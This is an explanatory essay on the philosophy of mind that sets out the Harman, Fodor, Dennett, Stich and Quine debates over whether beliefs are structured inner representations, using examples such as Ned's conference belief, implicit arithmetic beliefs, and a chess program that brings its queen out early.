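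However, we can explain a thermostat's behavior in the same way. We can say that it wants the room to be warmer and believes that the room will get warmer if the boiler is on, so it wants the boiler on. Yet nothing in its switch corresponds to the word "if". Perhaps, then, the structure belongs only to our description. Similarly, when we say that one pan of soup took longer to heat because it started 20 degrees colder, we use numbers, which we can add and subtract, but the soup contains no numerals.

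Harman's further premise is that Ned's belief is a cause of his desire. If the belief has this effect because of its conditional form, the form must be a feature of the state itself. We can better explain the thermostat's behavior by its wiring, without mentioning a conditional, but we have no comparable explanation for Ned. His belief is also more versatile than anything in a thermostat. If he learns that Paul stayed at home all year, he can infer that there was no conference. If he quarrels with Paul and wants him to keep away, the same belief gives him a reason not to hold one. A separable mental "if" would explain this versatility, although other mechanisms might too.

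Harman made only a modest claim for the argument. He thought common sense gave us some reason to believe that beliefs are real causes, and "the same weak sort of reason" to think that they have logical structure. He knew of no clearly better account of thought, and he found psychologists' more specific theories too speculative to rely on. In the same paper he worried that all belief might be merely implicit. His caution fits his general view of evidence in *Thought* (Harman, 1973), which described inductive reasoning as inference to the best explanation, in which we try to change our beliefs as little as possible while making them explain as much as possible. By this standard, we should accept that Ned's beliefs have structure as long as the best explanation of his behaviour requires it, though a better explanation could remove our reason to do so.

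### Sentences under analysis

Harman held in *Language, thought, and communication* that English speakers do much of their thinking in mental sentences of English. In his view, when one person tells another that the door is shut, both normally think of the door's being shut by using the sentence "The door is shut". He did not claim that this is the only way to think of it.

An ordinary English sentence can be ambiguous in a way that a thought is not. "They are visiting philosophers" can mean that they are philosophers on a visit or that they have gone to see some philosophers, and someone can believe the first without believing the second. Harman therefore held that we think with sentences under analysis, meaning sentences that are each paired with one particular grammatical structure. In this example, one structure groups "visiting" with "philosophers" and the other groups it with "are".

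The analysis must also distinguish the senses of a word. Harman thought that an arbitrary mark, such as a subscript, would be enough. A person might have "bank₁" for the place that keeps her money and "bank₂" for the side of a river. The subscripts only keep the two words apart, without defining them, so that she infers from "he is standing on the bank₂" that he may get his feet wet, but not from the same sentence with "bank₁". She doesn't need to know any grammar to hear a sentence as having one structure rather than another. Harman compared this with seeing a line drawing as a staircase from the front or from the back, which people who know no geometry can do easily.

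Harman found the rival decoding account in the work of the philosopher Jerrold Katz, who supposed that a listener translates what she hears into her inner code, using an inner dictionary and rules for combining word meanings. Harman pointed out that this account is circular if the inner code is English. If it is some other code, we still have to explain how its sentences get their meaning, and we can't keep answering that the thinker translates them into yet another code.

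Harman made the same objection to Donald Davidson, who held that a speaker understands a sentence by knowing the conditions under which it would be true. On this view, someone who understands "snow is white" knows that it is true if and only if snow is white. But to know this, she must already have some way of representing snow's being white. If she represents it with the words "snow is white", we haven't explained how she understands them, and if she uses an inner code, we have to ask about the code's meaning.

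Block (1986) later called the meaning of words on a page inherited, because a reader has to translate them, or at least convert them, into whatever she thinks with. At least some representations in the brain need no translation, and Block called their meaning autonomous. Translation can explain inherited meaning, but a theory of belief also has to explain autonomous meaning.

For Harman, a representation gets this kind of meaning from its conceptual role, the part it plays in perception, inference and action. Philosophers call such theories conceptual role semantics, and Harman took his version largely from Wilfrid Sellars. The word "door" in someone's thought means what it does because, for example, she thinks "there is a door" when she sees one, infers from "the door is shut" that she can't walk straight through, and reaches for the handle when she wants to leave. On this account, she understands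 an expression to the extent that she can use it in perceptual reports and reasoning, paraphrase sentences that contain it, and see what they imply.

Katz and Fodor had argued that listeners need an inner dictionary to detect that a sentence such as "The paint is silent" is defective in meaning. Harman replied that the sentence is odd only because paints don't make noise, and that if some did, we might want to know which were silent. He also quoted the linguist James McCawley's remark that someone who says his toothbrush is trying to kill him needs a psychiatrist, not an English teacher. Harman concluded that no line separates knowledge of word meanings from knowledge of the world, so any of a person's beliefs may help fix the role of her words.

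This conclusion makes it hard to see how two people can believe the same thing, because no two people have all the same beliefs, and so no word will have exactly the same role for both. If Paul knows far more about mechonetics than Ned, do they share the belief that there will be a conference on it? Harman's remarks on translation suggest an answer. We translate another person's words by looking for the scheme that makes his beliefs and usage most like our own overall, and we don't expect a perfect match. Likewise, Ned and Paul share the belief if its role is similar enough in each of them. This seems reasonable, but it makes sharing a belief a matter of degree, much as interpretationists would expect.

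Harman's two papers also seem to conflict on how the meaning of a mental sentence depends on its parts. In 1975 he thought the language we think in needed no compositional theory of meaning, which derives the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. In 1978 he wrote that what a mental state represents "must surely" depend on how its elements are combined. He can hold both views if the parts affect how the thinker uses the sentence but she doesn't have to work out its meaning from them. For example, Ned can reason with his conditional belief because it contains "if", and he doesn't first have to work out what it means.

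### Thinking in English

It isn't obvious what it would mean for a brain state to be an English sentence, since a brain contains neither ink nor sound. Harman explained the idea in a companion essay on language learning by comparing speech and writing. They are very different physically, but each spoken English word corresponds to a written one, and the same sequence of words forms the same sentence in both. English and Russian have no such correspondence. On the incorporation view, thoughts correspond to English sentences roughly as writing corresponds to speech. The words need not run through the thinker's head one after another. Speech is ordered in time and writing in space, and thought might be ordered in some third way.

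Harman gave four observations in favour of this view. People learning a second language eventually stop translating and find they can "think in" it. Learning a new branch of physics or mathematics seems inseparable from learning its vocabulary. Giving arbitrary labels to features of our surroundings seems to change how we perceive them. And in most conversations people think out loud rather than planning what they will say.

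A defender of decoding can explain the first observation by saying that translation becomes so fast and automatic with practice that the learner no longer notices it. The second is harder to explain, because if a student already had the inner code she needed to think about electrons, it would be surprising that she couldn't do so until she had learned how physicists talk. Harman argued in the 1975 paper that the decoding view needs an extra principle to explain why a first language makes new thoughts possible, whereas on the incorporation view the learner has acquired something new to think with. The labels support him less clearly, because a label could draw attention to a feature without becoming part of the system of thought.

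An experiment with children posed a problem for his fourth observation. In 1969 the psychologists Elizabeth Shipley, Carlota Smith and Lila Gleitman reported that children who spoke in a telegraphic style, leaving out many small words, obeyed complete, grammatical commands more readily than telegraphic ones. If the children were thinking out loud when they spoke, their thoughts were telegraphic, and telegraphic commands should have been the easiest to follow. They might instead have thought in the complete sentences they understood best, but then they were not simply thinking out loud.

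Harman accepted in the essay on language learning that this result supported some coding and decoding, and counted against the view he had defended in *Language, thought, and communication*. He retreated to a weaker version of that view, in which a thought might be only the logical structure that underlies an English sentence, with most of its words still in place, rather than the whole sentence under analysis. Thought would still depend on the thinker's language, but speaking would take more work than he had supposed.

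One might object that an English sentence and a French sentence can express the same thought, so the thought must be in neither language. Harman replied that a good translation may express a very similar thought without expressing exactly the same one. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Good translation doesn't always work this way. Translating a sentence as well as possible from English into French, and then from French into Russian, may produce a different sentence than translating it directly from English into Russian.

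The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What has language to do with perception?*, objected that Harman's view makes thought impossible for animals and for children who can't yet speak. That would follow if Harman had claimed that all thought is in a natural language, but he claimed only that some of it is. He still faces a difficulty, because experiments suggest that some infants and animals reason by elimination. If they do so with a mental "or", then a mental "or" cannot first come from learning the English word.

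Pylyshyn also had a positive argument for a separate code. People often remember a fact but forget how they learned it. A woman may know that a shop has moved without recalling whether she read about it, heard about it, or walked past the empty window. Pylyshyn took this to suggest that memories are in a form that belongs to no particular sense or natural language. Harman could answer that she remembers it in English however she found out. That answer is less convincing for a bilingual person who remembers some news but not which language she heard it in.

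In *Natural language and thought*, Hauser later defended a position like Harman's. He observed that the only creatures clearly able to think an unlimited range of new thoughts also have public languages to express them in. He also appealed to Occam's razor and to what he called the streetlight principle, that other things being equal one should look first under the lamp. We know that English exists, so we should see whether it can be our language of thought before inventing another. This is sensible advice about where to start, but our language of thought may still turn out not to be English.

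Harman called the four observations "very weak evidence" that some thought is in language, because his explanation of them was so unspecific. Common sense supported his argument about Ned, but it doesn't settle whether Ned's mental "if" is the English word. Harman didn't expect much help from neuroscience either. Both views describe the brain so abstractly that he found it hard to see how a mechanism could fit one but not the other.

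### Fodor's separate code

Fodor thought that English could not be the basic language of thought, because children have to learn it. To learn the word "chair", he argued, a child has to guess what it applies to and then test the guess. The guess might be that people call something a chair if it is a seat with a back for one person. But the child can't make this guess unless she can already represent seats, backs and people. If she represents them in a language she had to learn, the same problem arises for that language. Fodor concluded that there must be a language of thought that nobody has to learn.

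The argument seems to apply to every word that a speaker cannot define in other words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor argued that all lexical concepts, roughly those that we express with single words, are innate. Many people would take this to show that the argument is flawed. Harman avoids the conclusion by denying that learning a word always means matching it with something one could already think. A student may learn "electron" by gradually coming to use it in explanations, predictions and experiments, until it has a role that nothing in her thought had before.

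Saying that the code is innate also does not explain what gives its words their meanings. Fodor rejected every version of conceptual role semantics and relied on his causal account instead.

Fodor's arguments from productivity and systematicity concern the structure of thought more than its language. People can think a practically unlimited number of thoughts, most of which nobody has had before, with a finite brain. Suppose a creature has mental names for 20 people, and 20 mental verbs such as "admires" and "telephones". It can form 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 simple thoughts by putting a name on each side of a verb. Adding a mental "if" that can join any two of these lets it form another 64 million. It needs only 41 mental words and some rules for combining them. If its thoughts had no separable parts, it would need a different basic state for each one.

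One may object that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, or even 64 million, so there is no unlimited ability to explain. Fodor's argument from systematicity, based on pairs of thoughts such as those about Mengzi and Gaozi, avoids this objection because such pairs would be just as striking in a creature with only a dozen thoughts. Mental maps could also explain the pairs, but they fit Ned's case less well. A map can show Paul in Pittsburgh, but it is hard to see how it could show that he will be there if Ned holds a conference without a symbol that works like the word "if".

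Neither argument shows that the mental words are innate, so Harman can accept both and say that English supplies many of the parts of inner sentences. He and Fodor agreed that belief probably involves such sentences but disagreed about where they come from. According to Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, it is widely accepted that thought comes first and that the words of a public language get their meaning from its speakers' mental states. Fodor's view fits this picture well, while Harman's fits it only partly. Harman agreed that a theory of what people communicate must presuppose a theory of what they think, but he held that people do much of their thinking in a language they learned from others.

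The word "mentalese" can obscure this disagreement. Pylyshyn used it for a code distinct from any natural language. In the 1975 paper, Harman sometimes used it the same way when discussing Katz, but he also wrote that on the incorporation view a speaker's mentalese includes her natural language. In the paper about Ned, he never used the word and referred instead to a "system of mental representation". It is fair to say that on Harman's view Ned thinks in mentalese, though much of that mentalese may be English.

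### Dennett's two patterns

Dennett did not dispute the explanation of why Ned wants to hold a conference. In *True Believers*, he asked why explanations and predictions of this kind work so well. One answer is that evolution has designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to. Dennett thought this true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the machinery in our heads produces the result.

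Theories of the underlying mechanism differed. A follower of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner would say that when we say someone wants ice cream, we are summarising a long history in which eating it was rewarding. A defender of the language of thought hypothesis would say that the beliefs we attribute correspond to mental sentences, and that physical processes in the brain match the inferences we expect the person to make.

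Dennett argued that people who find the second theory obvious treat two empirical claims as one. The first is that the intentional stance picks out an objective pattern in behaviour. The second is that a pattern inside the brain, with roughly the same structure, produces the pattern in behaviour. In Ned's case, the pattern in behaviour is that he tends to do what would bring Paul to Pittsburgh if his beliefs were true. We might predict that he will book a hall, invite speakers and make sure Paul hears about the conference, and that he will drop the plan if Paul moves to Pittsburgh anyway. The pattern in the brain would consist of states with parts for Paul, Pittsburgh and "if", which interact as the commonsense principle describes.

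Dennett called the reasons for accepting the second claim "not overwhelming", and one can doubt it without doubting that people have beliefs. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the success of our explanations proves that there are sentences in the brain. But Harman argued only that our best explanation treats beliefs as structured causes, and that this gives us a weak reason to suppose that they are.

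Dennett's reason for taking the second claim seriously came from engineering. When designers try to make a machine more versatile, they face combinatorial explosion, in which a small increase in what the machine has to deal with produces an enormous increase in its complexity. If our imaginary creature with 20 names learns two more, the number of conditional thoughts open to it rises from 64 million to almost 94 million. A designer who had given it a separate state for each thought would have to add 30 million. The brain is finite, compact and fast, yet it can keep learning new words and new kinds of behaviour almost without limit. Dennett inferred that it must use an economical system of representation that can be extended indefinitely. Human language was the only known model of such a system, so the argument for a language of thought came down to the question "what else could it be?"

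For this reason Dennett recommended that scientists pursue the hypothesis as far as they could. The strength of such an argument depends on how thoroughly people have searched for alternatives, and Dennett said only that nobody had yet imagined a plausible alternative in any detail. He also noted that every language-of-thought model so far had itself succumbed to some form of combinatorial explosion.

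Mental sentences take little space to store, but a thinker must also find the relevant ones. Someone with 8,000 beliefs stored as separate sentences would have to check about 32 million pairs to make sure that no two conflict, and some conflicts only appear among three or more beliefs. When Ned hears that Paul has broken his leg, he sees at once that the conference may no longer bring him to Pittsburgh, without having compared the news with everything else he believes. A mental "if" helps explain what Ned does with his belief about the conference once he has thought of it, but we also need to explain how he thinks of it at the right moment.

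Dennett predicted that some version of the hypothesis would prove correct and allowed "great latitude for attenuation", but he did not say in *True Believers* how much its defenders could give up. Some beliefs might have separate parts while others did not, or the parts might correspond only loosely to words. A version weak enough to allow all this would still explain why Ned can reason with conditionals, but it would not guarantee that every belief we correctly attribute to him is a state of his brain.

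## Believing that 104 + 3 = 107 without having stored it

Ned believes that 104 + 3 = 107. If someone asks him for the sum, he answers at once, and if a shop charges him 108 for items priced at 104 and 3, he complains. But he has probably never considered this sum before, and it is unlikely that his brain had already stored it. Harman used the example in *Is There Mental Representation?* to show that people can believe something without having represented it explicitly, even unconsciously.

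Harman opened the paper with the thought that people obviously have beliefs, so they obviously have mental representations of what they believe. But if Ned can believe that 104 + 3 = 107 without representing it, we need some further reason to think he represents anything.

### A stored core

The usual solution is to say that Ned's brain stores a limited core of beliefs, and that he implicitly believes whatever follows fairly obviously from that core. The core might contain the sums of single digits and a method for adding longer numbers. Ned can then use the method to get from 4 + 3 = 7 to 104 + 3 = 107 without any real thought.

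Anyone who thinks the brain stores beliefs needs a repair like this, if only to save space. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) quoted an estimate by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. Dennett thought this much too low. He knew that salt is sodium chloride, but also that it is good on eggs, that nobody makes tweed coats out of it, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. Arithmetic alone would use up the million elements, since there are a million ways to add two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Storing all those answers still wouldn't enable someone to add 3 to 1,001.

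The repair depends on the word "obviously". The rules of arithmetic entail that 17 × 23 = 391 just as strictly as they entail that 104 + 3 = 107, but most people don't believe the first until they have worked it out. We also can't say that people believe whatever they could reach by obvious steps. Many adults find it obvious that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 3 = 51, and that 340 + 51 = 391. If every obvious consequence of an implicit belief were another implicit belief, they would already believe that 17 × 23 = 391, and a long enough chain would give them the answer to any multiplication. So we have to say how many steps a person can take without effort and how much she can keep in mind along the way.

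What is obvious differs from person to person. Someone who notices that 19 × 21 is one less than 20 × 20 sees immediately that it is 399, while someone who knows the same multiplication tables but always works column by column needs a pencil. A child who adds by counting on from the first number gets from 104 to 107 in three steps. She needs 104 steps for 3 + 104, unless she has picked up that the order doesn't matter. Dennett described a child whose answers show that she has caught on to this, although she couldn't state the principle or understand it if someone else did. He asked whether we should count it among her beliefs. Whether or not we do, having caught on to it affects which sums are obvious to her.

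So what a person implicitly believes depends on how she reasons as well as on what she has stored, and the account is incomplete without a theory of her inferences. We can't supply that theory just by adding more sentences to the core. Dennett imagined a mechanism attached to the core that finds the relevant sentences and draws conclusions from them. To detect that "all cats are black" conflicts with "my cat is brown", it has to find "what is black is not brown" and identify it as relevant. If it could do so only by looking up sentences of its own, it would need another mechanism to find and apply those, and so on without end.

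Dennett took the point from Lewis Carroll's story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. The Tortoise accepts that too, then asks for another premise of the same kind. Dennett concluded that the brain must hold at least some of its information in a form other than sentences, because a person doing a sum must at some point add without consulting another sentence.

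### Harman's doubt

We say Ned believes that 104 + 3 = 107 because he can answer correctly when asked. Harman wondered whether all beliefs might be like this. Perhaps people have only abilities to respond suitably to questions and other situations, and beliefs are merely "part of an interpretation we make". He extended this doubt to beliefs that a person is consciously thinking about. He accepted that people have beliefs, but asked what reason there is to suppose that beliefs cause anything. If his suspicion is right, Ned believes that the conference will attract Paul in the same way that he believes the sum, and something else in Ned makes him book the hall.

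Harman tried several arguments against this suspicion. One is that believing something implicitly may mean being disposed to believe it explicitly when the question arises, so implicit belief makes sense only if people can form explicit beliefs. But the disposition might simply be to say "107" aloud or write it. Harman compared the view that people think in a medium other than language, and that English is implicit in their thoughts only because they are disposed to speak or write it. Someone who holds this view doesn't have to suppose that anyone has English sentences in the head.

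But Ned can also say "107" silently to himself. Harman answered that this could be a mental representation of a spoken word without itself being in language, much as imagining a trumpet doesn't put a trumpet in one's head. On this account, silent speech needn't be in English, but it still involves an explicit mental representation. A behaviourist who rejects all such representations would need another account of silent speech.

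Harman then weakened the premise to say only that an implicit believer must be disposed to form an explicit representation, inside or outside the head. Ned can satisfy this by talking. Dogs and babies can't, yet they seem to have beliefs, so they would have to form their representations inside their heads. Speakers would have to do the same for any thought they can't put into words. Harman wasn't sure this was conclusive either. Some philosophers and psychologists deny that creatures without language have beliefs in the full sense, and hold that we can attribute implicit beliefs to them only so far as we can interpret their behaviour as itself representing how things are. If a dog digs where it buried a bone, the digging would represent the bone as being there.

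This way out seems strained, because digging could equally well represent the ground as soft or the day as hot, unless we have already decided what the dog wants and believes. But a behaviourist can accept it without contradicting himself. Harman did not say what the behaviourist should do about thoughts that cannot be put into words.

The argument Harman found most plausible appeals to the meaning of "implicit". If a will leaves all the testator's property to her nephew, it implicitly leaves him her piano, but only because it contains an explicit statement that implies this. Likewise, one might argue, nobody can believe anything implicitly without explicit beliefs that imply it. Harman rejected this as a proof, because behaviourists can deny the conclusion without logical error. They can say that Ned's belief about the sum is implicit in his habits, or in the way his brain works. Harman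 claimed only that our best present account of implicit belief explains it in terms of explicit belief.

Even here he admitted that he wasn't altogether sure what the best account was, beyond common sense. So he drew only the same weak conclusion as in Ned's case, that we have some reason to count explicit representations among the causes of what people do. He also called the situation unstable, because psychologists might develop a theory, independent of common sense, in which representations play no important role. This reason would then disappear.

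The sums also show that the best account is incomplete at the point where Harman relied on it, since nobody has said what makes a consequence obvious. The rival view is incomplete too. Someone who can answer a million new questions must have something in her that produces the answers, and calling it an ability to respond appropriately doesn't explain what it is.

### Lines of longitude

Dennett raised a similar problem in another essay in *Brainstorms*, his reply to Michael Arbib and Keith Gunderson. He asked whether believing that 100 is less than 101 is a different state from believing that 100 is less than 102. If it is, we might expect to find two different physical states in the believer, and would then have to look for a third for 103, a fourth for 104, and so on indefinitely.

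Dennett argued that we can never attribute just one belief to a system, because anyone who held that belief would have to hold indefinitely many others. Some of the beliefs we attribute may match a distinct state of the system. A machine that recognises faces might have a part that enters a particular state whenever it meets a face for the second time, and an engineer could reasonably label that state the conviction that it has seen the face before. But the machine's behaviour may justify many other attributions equally well, and most of them will match no distinct state. If its programmer says that it ignores blemishes, she means that its design makes it behave as someone who ignored blemishes would, not that it notices a mole and then performs an act of ignoring it.

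He compared looking for a separate state behind every belief to a mistake about geography. Someone who has seen the bronze plaque at Greenwich, or a row of posts along the Equator, might conclude that every line of longitude and latitude must be made of something. In the middle of the ocean, they would have to say the line was a trail of water molecules, which would change with every wave.

The comparison with longitude shows how a belief could be objective without being an object in the head. At 30 degrees west, the sun reaches its highest point two hours later than it does at Greenwich, no matter who measures it. A ship's longitude is therefore a fact about the ship, even though no physical line marks it. Dennett weakened the point when he wrote in the same passage that the story we tell about a system's beliefs is largely "a calculator's fiction", because we don't regard a ship's longitude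 as a fiction.

Longitude is a better model for the belief that 104 + 3 = 107 than for Ned's belief about the conference. A captain may say that his ship sank at 30 degrees west, but he wouldn't give the longitude as the cause. If all beliefs were like longitudes, "he booked the hall because he thought Paul would come" would place Ned's action in a pattern without naming anything that caused it. Harman thought that in ordinary explanations like this one, we do mean to name a cause.

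Dennett allowed that some beliefs may correspond to distinct states of the brain, so he and Harman could agree about which of a person's beliefs do. They would still disagree about the rest, which Harman derived from the stored beliefs and Dennett attributed on the same grounds as any other belief.

### The chess program and its queen

In 1977 Dennett reviewed Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, and he later reprinted the review in *Brainstorms* as "A Cure for the Common Code?". Fodor had claimed that to believe something is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence that means it. Dennett pointed out that his readers had long believed that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them. Fodor could say that they had all been carrying around a sentence about zebras and overcoats, which is incredible. Or he could say that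 it was enough that they would produce such a sentence in the right circumstances. But that makes belief a disposition, and Fodor had dismissed such theories by joking that, if paid enough, he would stand on his head whenever someone said "chair", and he would still know what the word meant.

Dennett also doubted that beliefs would correspond to whatever inner sentences there are. He credited a woman called Mary and a robot called Sally with the same beliefs, as he later did with Tweedledum and Tweedledee, even though Sally's program reaches the same results as Mary by different computations. Sally may be slower than Mary or make different mistakes, but Dennett didn't think we attribute beliefs in order to predict such differences.

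Suppose Mary has to count up from 3 to add 104, while Sally answers at once. Someone who thinks our core beliefs are stored sentences could say that only Sally already believes that 3 + 104 = 107. Dennett would have to say that they both believe it and that Mary is slow to say so, though he too needs some limit on how long a person can take to answer and still count as believing it.

Dennett's best-known example came from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

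Suppose a chess program scores a position higher for every move its pieces could make. A queen in the middle of an otherwise empty board can move to 27 squares and a knight to only eight, so freeing the queen tends to raise the score a great deal. The program will often bring its queen out early, even if its author never considered when queens should move.

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) replied that Dennett had confused the rules a machine follows with the data it works on. A pocket calculator can add 104 and 3 without containing any statement of how to add, because its circuits do the adding, but it must hold the two numbers in some form while it does so. Similarly, Fodor said, a chess program needs an explicit representation of a rule only if consulting the rule is one of its steps. Dennett's program never consults a rule about getting its queen out, so Fodor didn't expect to find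 one. But the program does compute with the actual and possible positions of the pieces, so Fodor's theory is false of the machine unless those positions are explicitly represented.

His slogan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the language of thought, was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". It applies only when a belief occurs as an episode in someone's thinking. Ned needs no inner sentence about 104 + 3 while he is asleep. But if he is adding up a bill for 104, 3 and 5 dollars, he has to keep 107 in mind while he adds the 5, so the slogan applies.

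Fodor used the same distinction to answer an old joke against his view, that if behaving in accordance with a rule showed that the rule was represented, the planets would have to represent Kepler's laws. He replied that a rule is represented only if it is the content of a state that causes the behaviour, and Kepler's laws are not the content of any state that causes the planets to move as they do. Dennett was closer to Fodor on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests. He had said that even if hamsters' choices were just what probability theory recommends, he saw no reason to expect formulas of probability theory in their brains.

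### What Fodor gave up

Fodor's reply saves his theory, but in making it he concedes that some useful belief attributions don't pick out any state that his theory describes. The rival designer could naturally have said that the program moved its queen because it thought it should get her out early. If Fodor is right, the scoring rule caused the move, and no such thought did. This is awkward for Harman too, because he inferred that Ned's belief is a cause from the same kind of explanation. We need a way to distinguish Ned's belief about the conference from the program's belief about its queen.

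A second program might contain the line "get the queen out early" and consult it before every move. The two programs might play the same openings for years, but there would be a real difference between them even if ordinary play never revealed it. Deleting the line from the second program would change what it does with its queen and little else. To stop the first from bringing its queen out early, we would have to change how it gives credit for moves, which would also change how it treats its rooks and bishops. The second program could also combine its line with others, such as "keep any piece at home if the opponent is likely to chase it."

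We can't read a person's program, but we can time people and study their mistakes. Dennett gave the example of dividing 67 by 12. You can keep subtracting 12, leaving 55, 43, 31, 19 and 7, and count the subtractions, or you can use long division. Both give 5 with 7 left over, but someone who subtracts should take longer when the answer is larger, and may lose count.

Fodor had cited evidence that people find it easier to follow an instruction to take the spades out of a pack of cards than one to leave in all the cards that are not spades, although both have the same result. This suggests that they work with some inner version of the instruction, and that its form matters as well as its meaning. Dennett accepted that the evidence showed that something functions in some ways like a representation. He doubted that we could generalise from it, because insects also learn to tell things apart,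 and it is much less plausible that they do so by formulating hypotheses.

This evidence concerns what people do while working on a task, so it supports Fodor's restricted claim. It doesn't show that the beliefs we attribute to them the rest of the time are stored individually.

Fodor didn't expect his theory to sort mental states exactly as common sense does. It includes inner representations that aren't anybody's beliefs or desires, which he thought was harmless. He pointed out that physics supports our everyday distinction between liquids and solids, even though its closest category to liquids includes glass. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, asked what Fodor would say if the inner causes of behaviour turned out to be too unlike beliefs to support common sense at all. He compared this to the history of genetics. Biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as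 simple units written in DNA, and might never have understood the details otherwise, but those details may show that nothing quite fits the original idea of a gene.

The comparison with glass applies only to the states that Fodor's theory adds to those common sense recognises. The theory also leaves out ordinary beliefs about zebras, salt and sums, which is a separate problem because such beliefs vastly outnumber those a brain could store. If physicists told us that hardly any of the things we call liquids were liquid, we would probably conclude that they were talking about something else.

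Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, argued that to believe something is to be disposed to use an appropriate representation of it in reasoning and making decisions. On this view, Ned believes that 104 + 3 = 107, whether or not he has stored it, because he would use that result if he had a bill to add up. Kaye thus accepted that belief is a disposition, a conclusion Dennett had thought would embarrass Fodor, but still held that reasoning works on representations.

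Harman's question about dispositions applies here too, since someone could ask why Ned must be disposed to use an inner representation when saying the right number might be enough. Kaye's answer rests on psychological theories that explain behaviour by inner representations, and he claimed only modest success for them. Given a pencil and a couple of minutes, most adults would work out that 17 × 23 = 391 and use the result, so Kaye must also say how readily a person has to produce a result before we can say that she believed it all along.

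## Whether there is always one correct attribution

People also get sums wrong, which is a problem for the intentional stance. Someone who takes the stance attributes the beliefs that a rational agent ought to have, and nobody ought to believe that 25 − 12 = 11.

### Wrong change at a lemonade stand

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique first published in 1981, described a boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives a customer too little change. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the customer pays with a quarter (25 cents). The boy should give back 13 cents, but he hands over a dime and a penny, which make 11. Several false beliefs would explain this.

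| What the boy might believe | What he would then probably do |
|---|---|
| A quarter is worth 23 cents | Swap a quarter for 23 pennies |
| 25 − 12 = 11 | Answer "11" if someone asks him for the difference |
| The lemonade costs 14 cents | Ask the next customer for 14 cents |
| A dime is worth 12 cents | Swap a dime for 12 pennies |
| He has handed over a dime and three pennies | Expect to see three pennies in the customer's hand |

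He might also have made no mistake and simply want to keep the 2 cents.

Stich said he would first assume that the boy wasn't yet very good at doing sums in his head. Dennett had written in *Brainstorms* that when we predict someone's behaviour wrongly, we first suppose that they missed some information or had different priorities, and only later question their rationality. Stich thought this was true only of mistakes we can't easily imagine making ourselves.

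He contrasted two factory employees. Oscar, an engineer, failed to stop a dangerous operation. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have known that the data entailed it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the explosion. We readily accept that Oscar didn't believe the equation. Otto was supposed to order an evacuation if a red light flashed, but didn't. He says he saw the light, had memorised the instruction and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We start looking for a hidden motive in Otto's case.

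An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. If only such an agent could have beliefs, Stich argued, we couldn't say that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window. Psychologists who study errors in reasoning couldn't state their hypotheses. Dennett had written that when someone's statements contradict each other, there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". Stich replied that this holds by definition for ideally rational systems but not for people, since we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

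Dennett might answer that natural selection has made people nearly rational, so the ideal of rationality is seldom far wrong. Stich found hints of this argument in Dennett's work and rejected it, because selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill after eating something may do well to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett replied that Stich's explanation leaves open exactly what the boy believed. Suppose we ask him, and he says that a quarter is worth 25 cents, a dime is worth 10, his lemonade costs 12, and 25 − 12 = 13. Then he looks at the coins in the customer's hand, blushes, and gives the customer another 2 cents. We can be fairly confident that he thought he had given the right change. But his answers count against most of the beliefs in the table, and asking him may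 have changed what he believed. Dennett thought that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly which false belief the person had.

If two interpretations predict the boy's behaviour equally well and no other does better, it is an objective fact that they tie, so belief is not a matter of taste. Similarly, a real pattern can have an objectively blurred edge.

Stich is right that we attribute mistakes, and even inconsistent beliefs, to people without any sense of paradox. But "he isn't good at sums" is rather like "the clock runs slow". It describes how well something works without specifying which false belief to attribute.

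Harman's account suggests there could be a further fact, which the boy's later answers don't reveal. Perhaps he skipped two numbers while counting up from 12 to 25, and so took the change to be 11 cents. Or perhaps he worked out that it was 13, but picked up one penny instead of three. If he miscounted, a state that represented 11 cents as the right change helped cause him to give that amount. If he only picked up the wrong coins, there was no such state. Dennett could accept this difference and explain it from the design stance, but he would have little reason to call the state a belief if it lasted a second and vanished as soon as anyone asked about it. Common sense does seem to allow for beliefs this brief, so here Harman's account has an advantage, provided psychologists could find such a state.

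### Two ways of turning numbers into sets

If Quine was right about translation, even a complete record of the boy's brain activity might not settle what he was thinking. Quine's linguist hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but whenever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts attached to one another. By adjusting the rest of the translation, the linguist could translate the word as "attached rabbit parts" and still account for everything the speaker says. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's thesis is that there are always such alternatives.

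In *Replies*, Quine (1968) accepted that physicists face a problem similar to the linguist's, because incompatible physical theories could fit all possible observations. But he thought that even after settling on a physical theory, we would still have to choose a translation. If so, the linguist's problem is not only a lack of evidence, because even a complete physical description of the speaker's brain would not settle which translation to choose.

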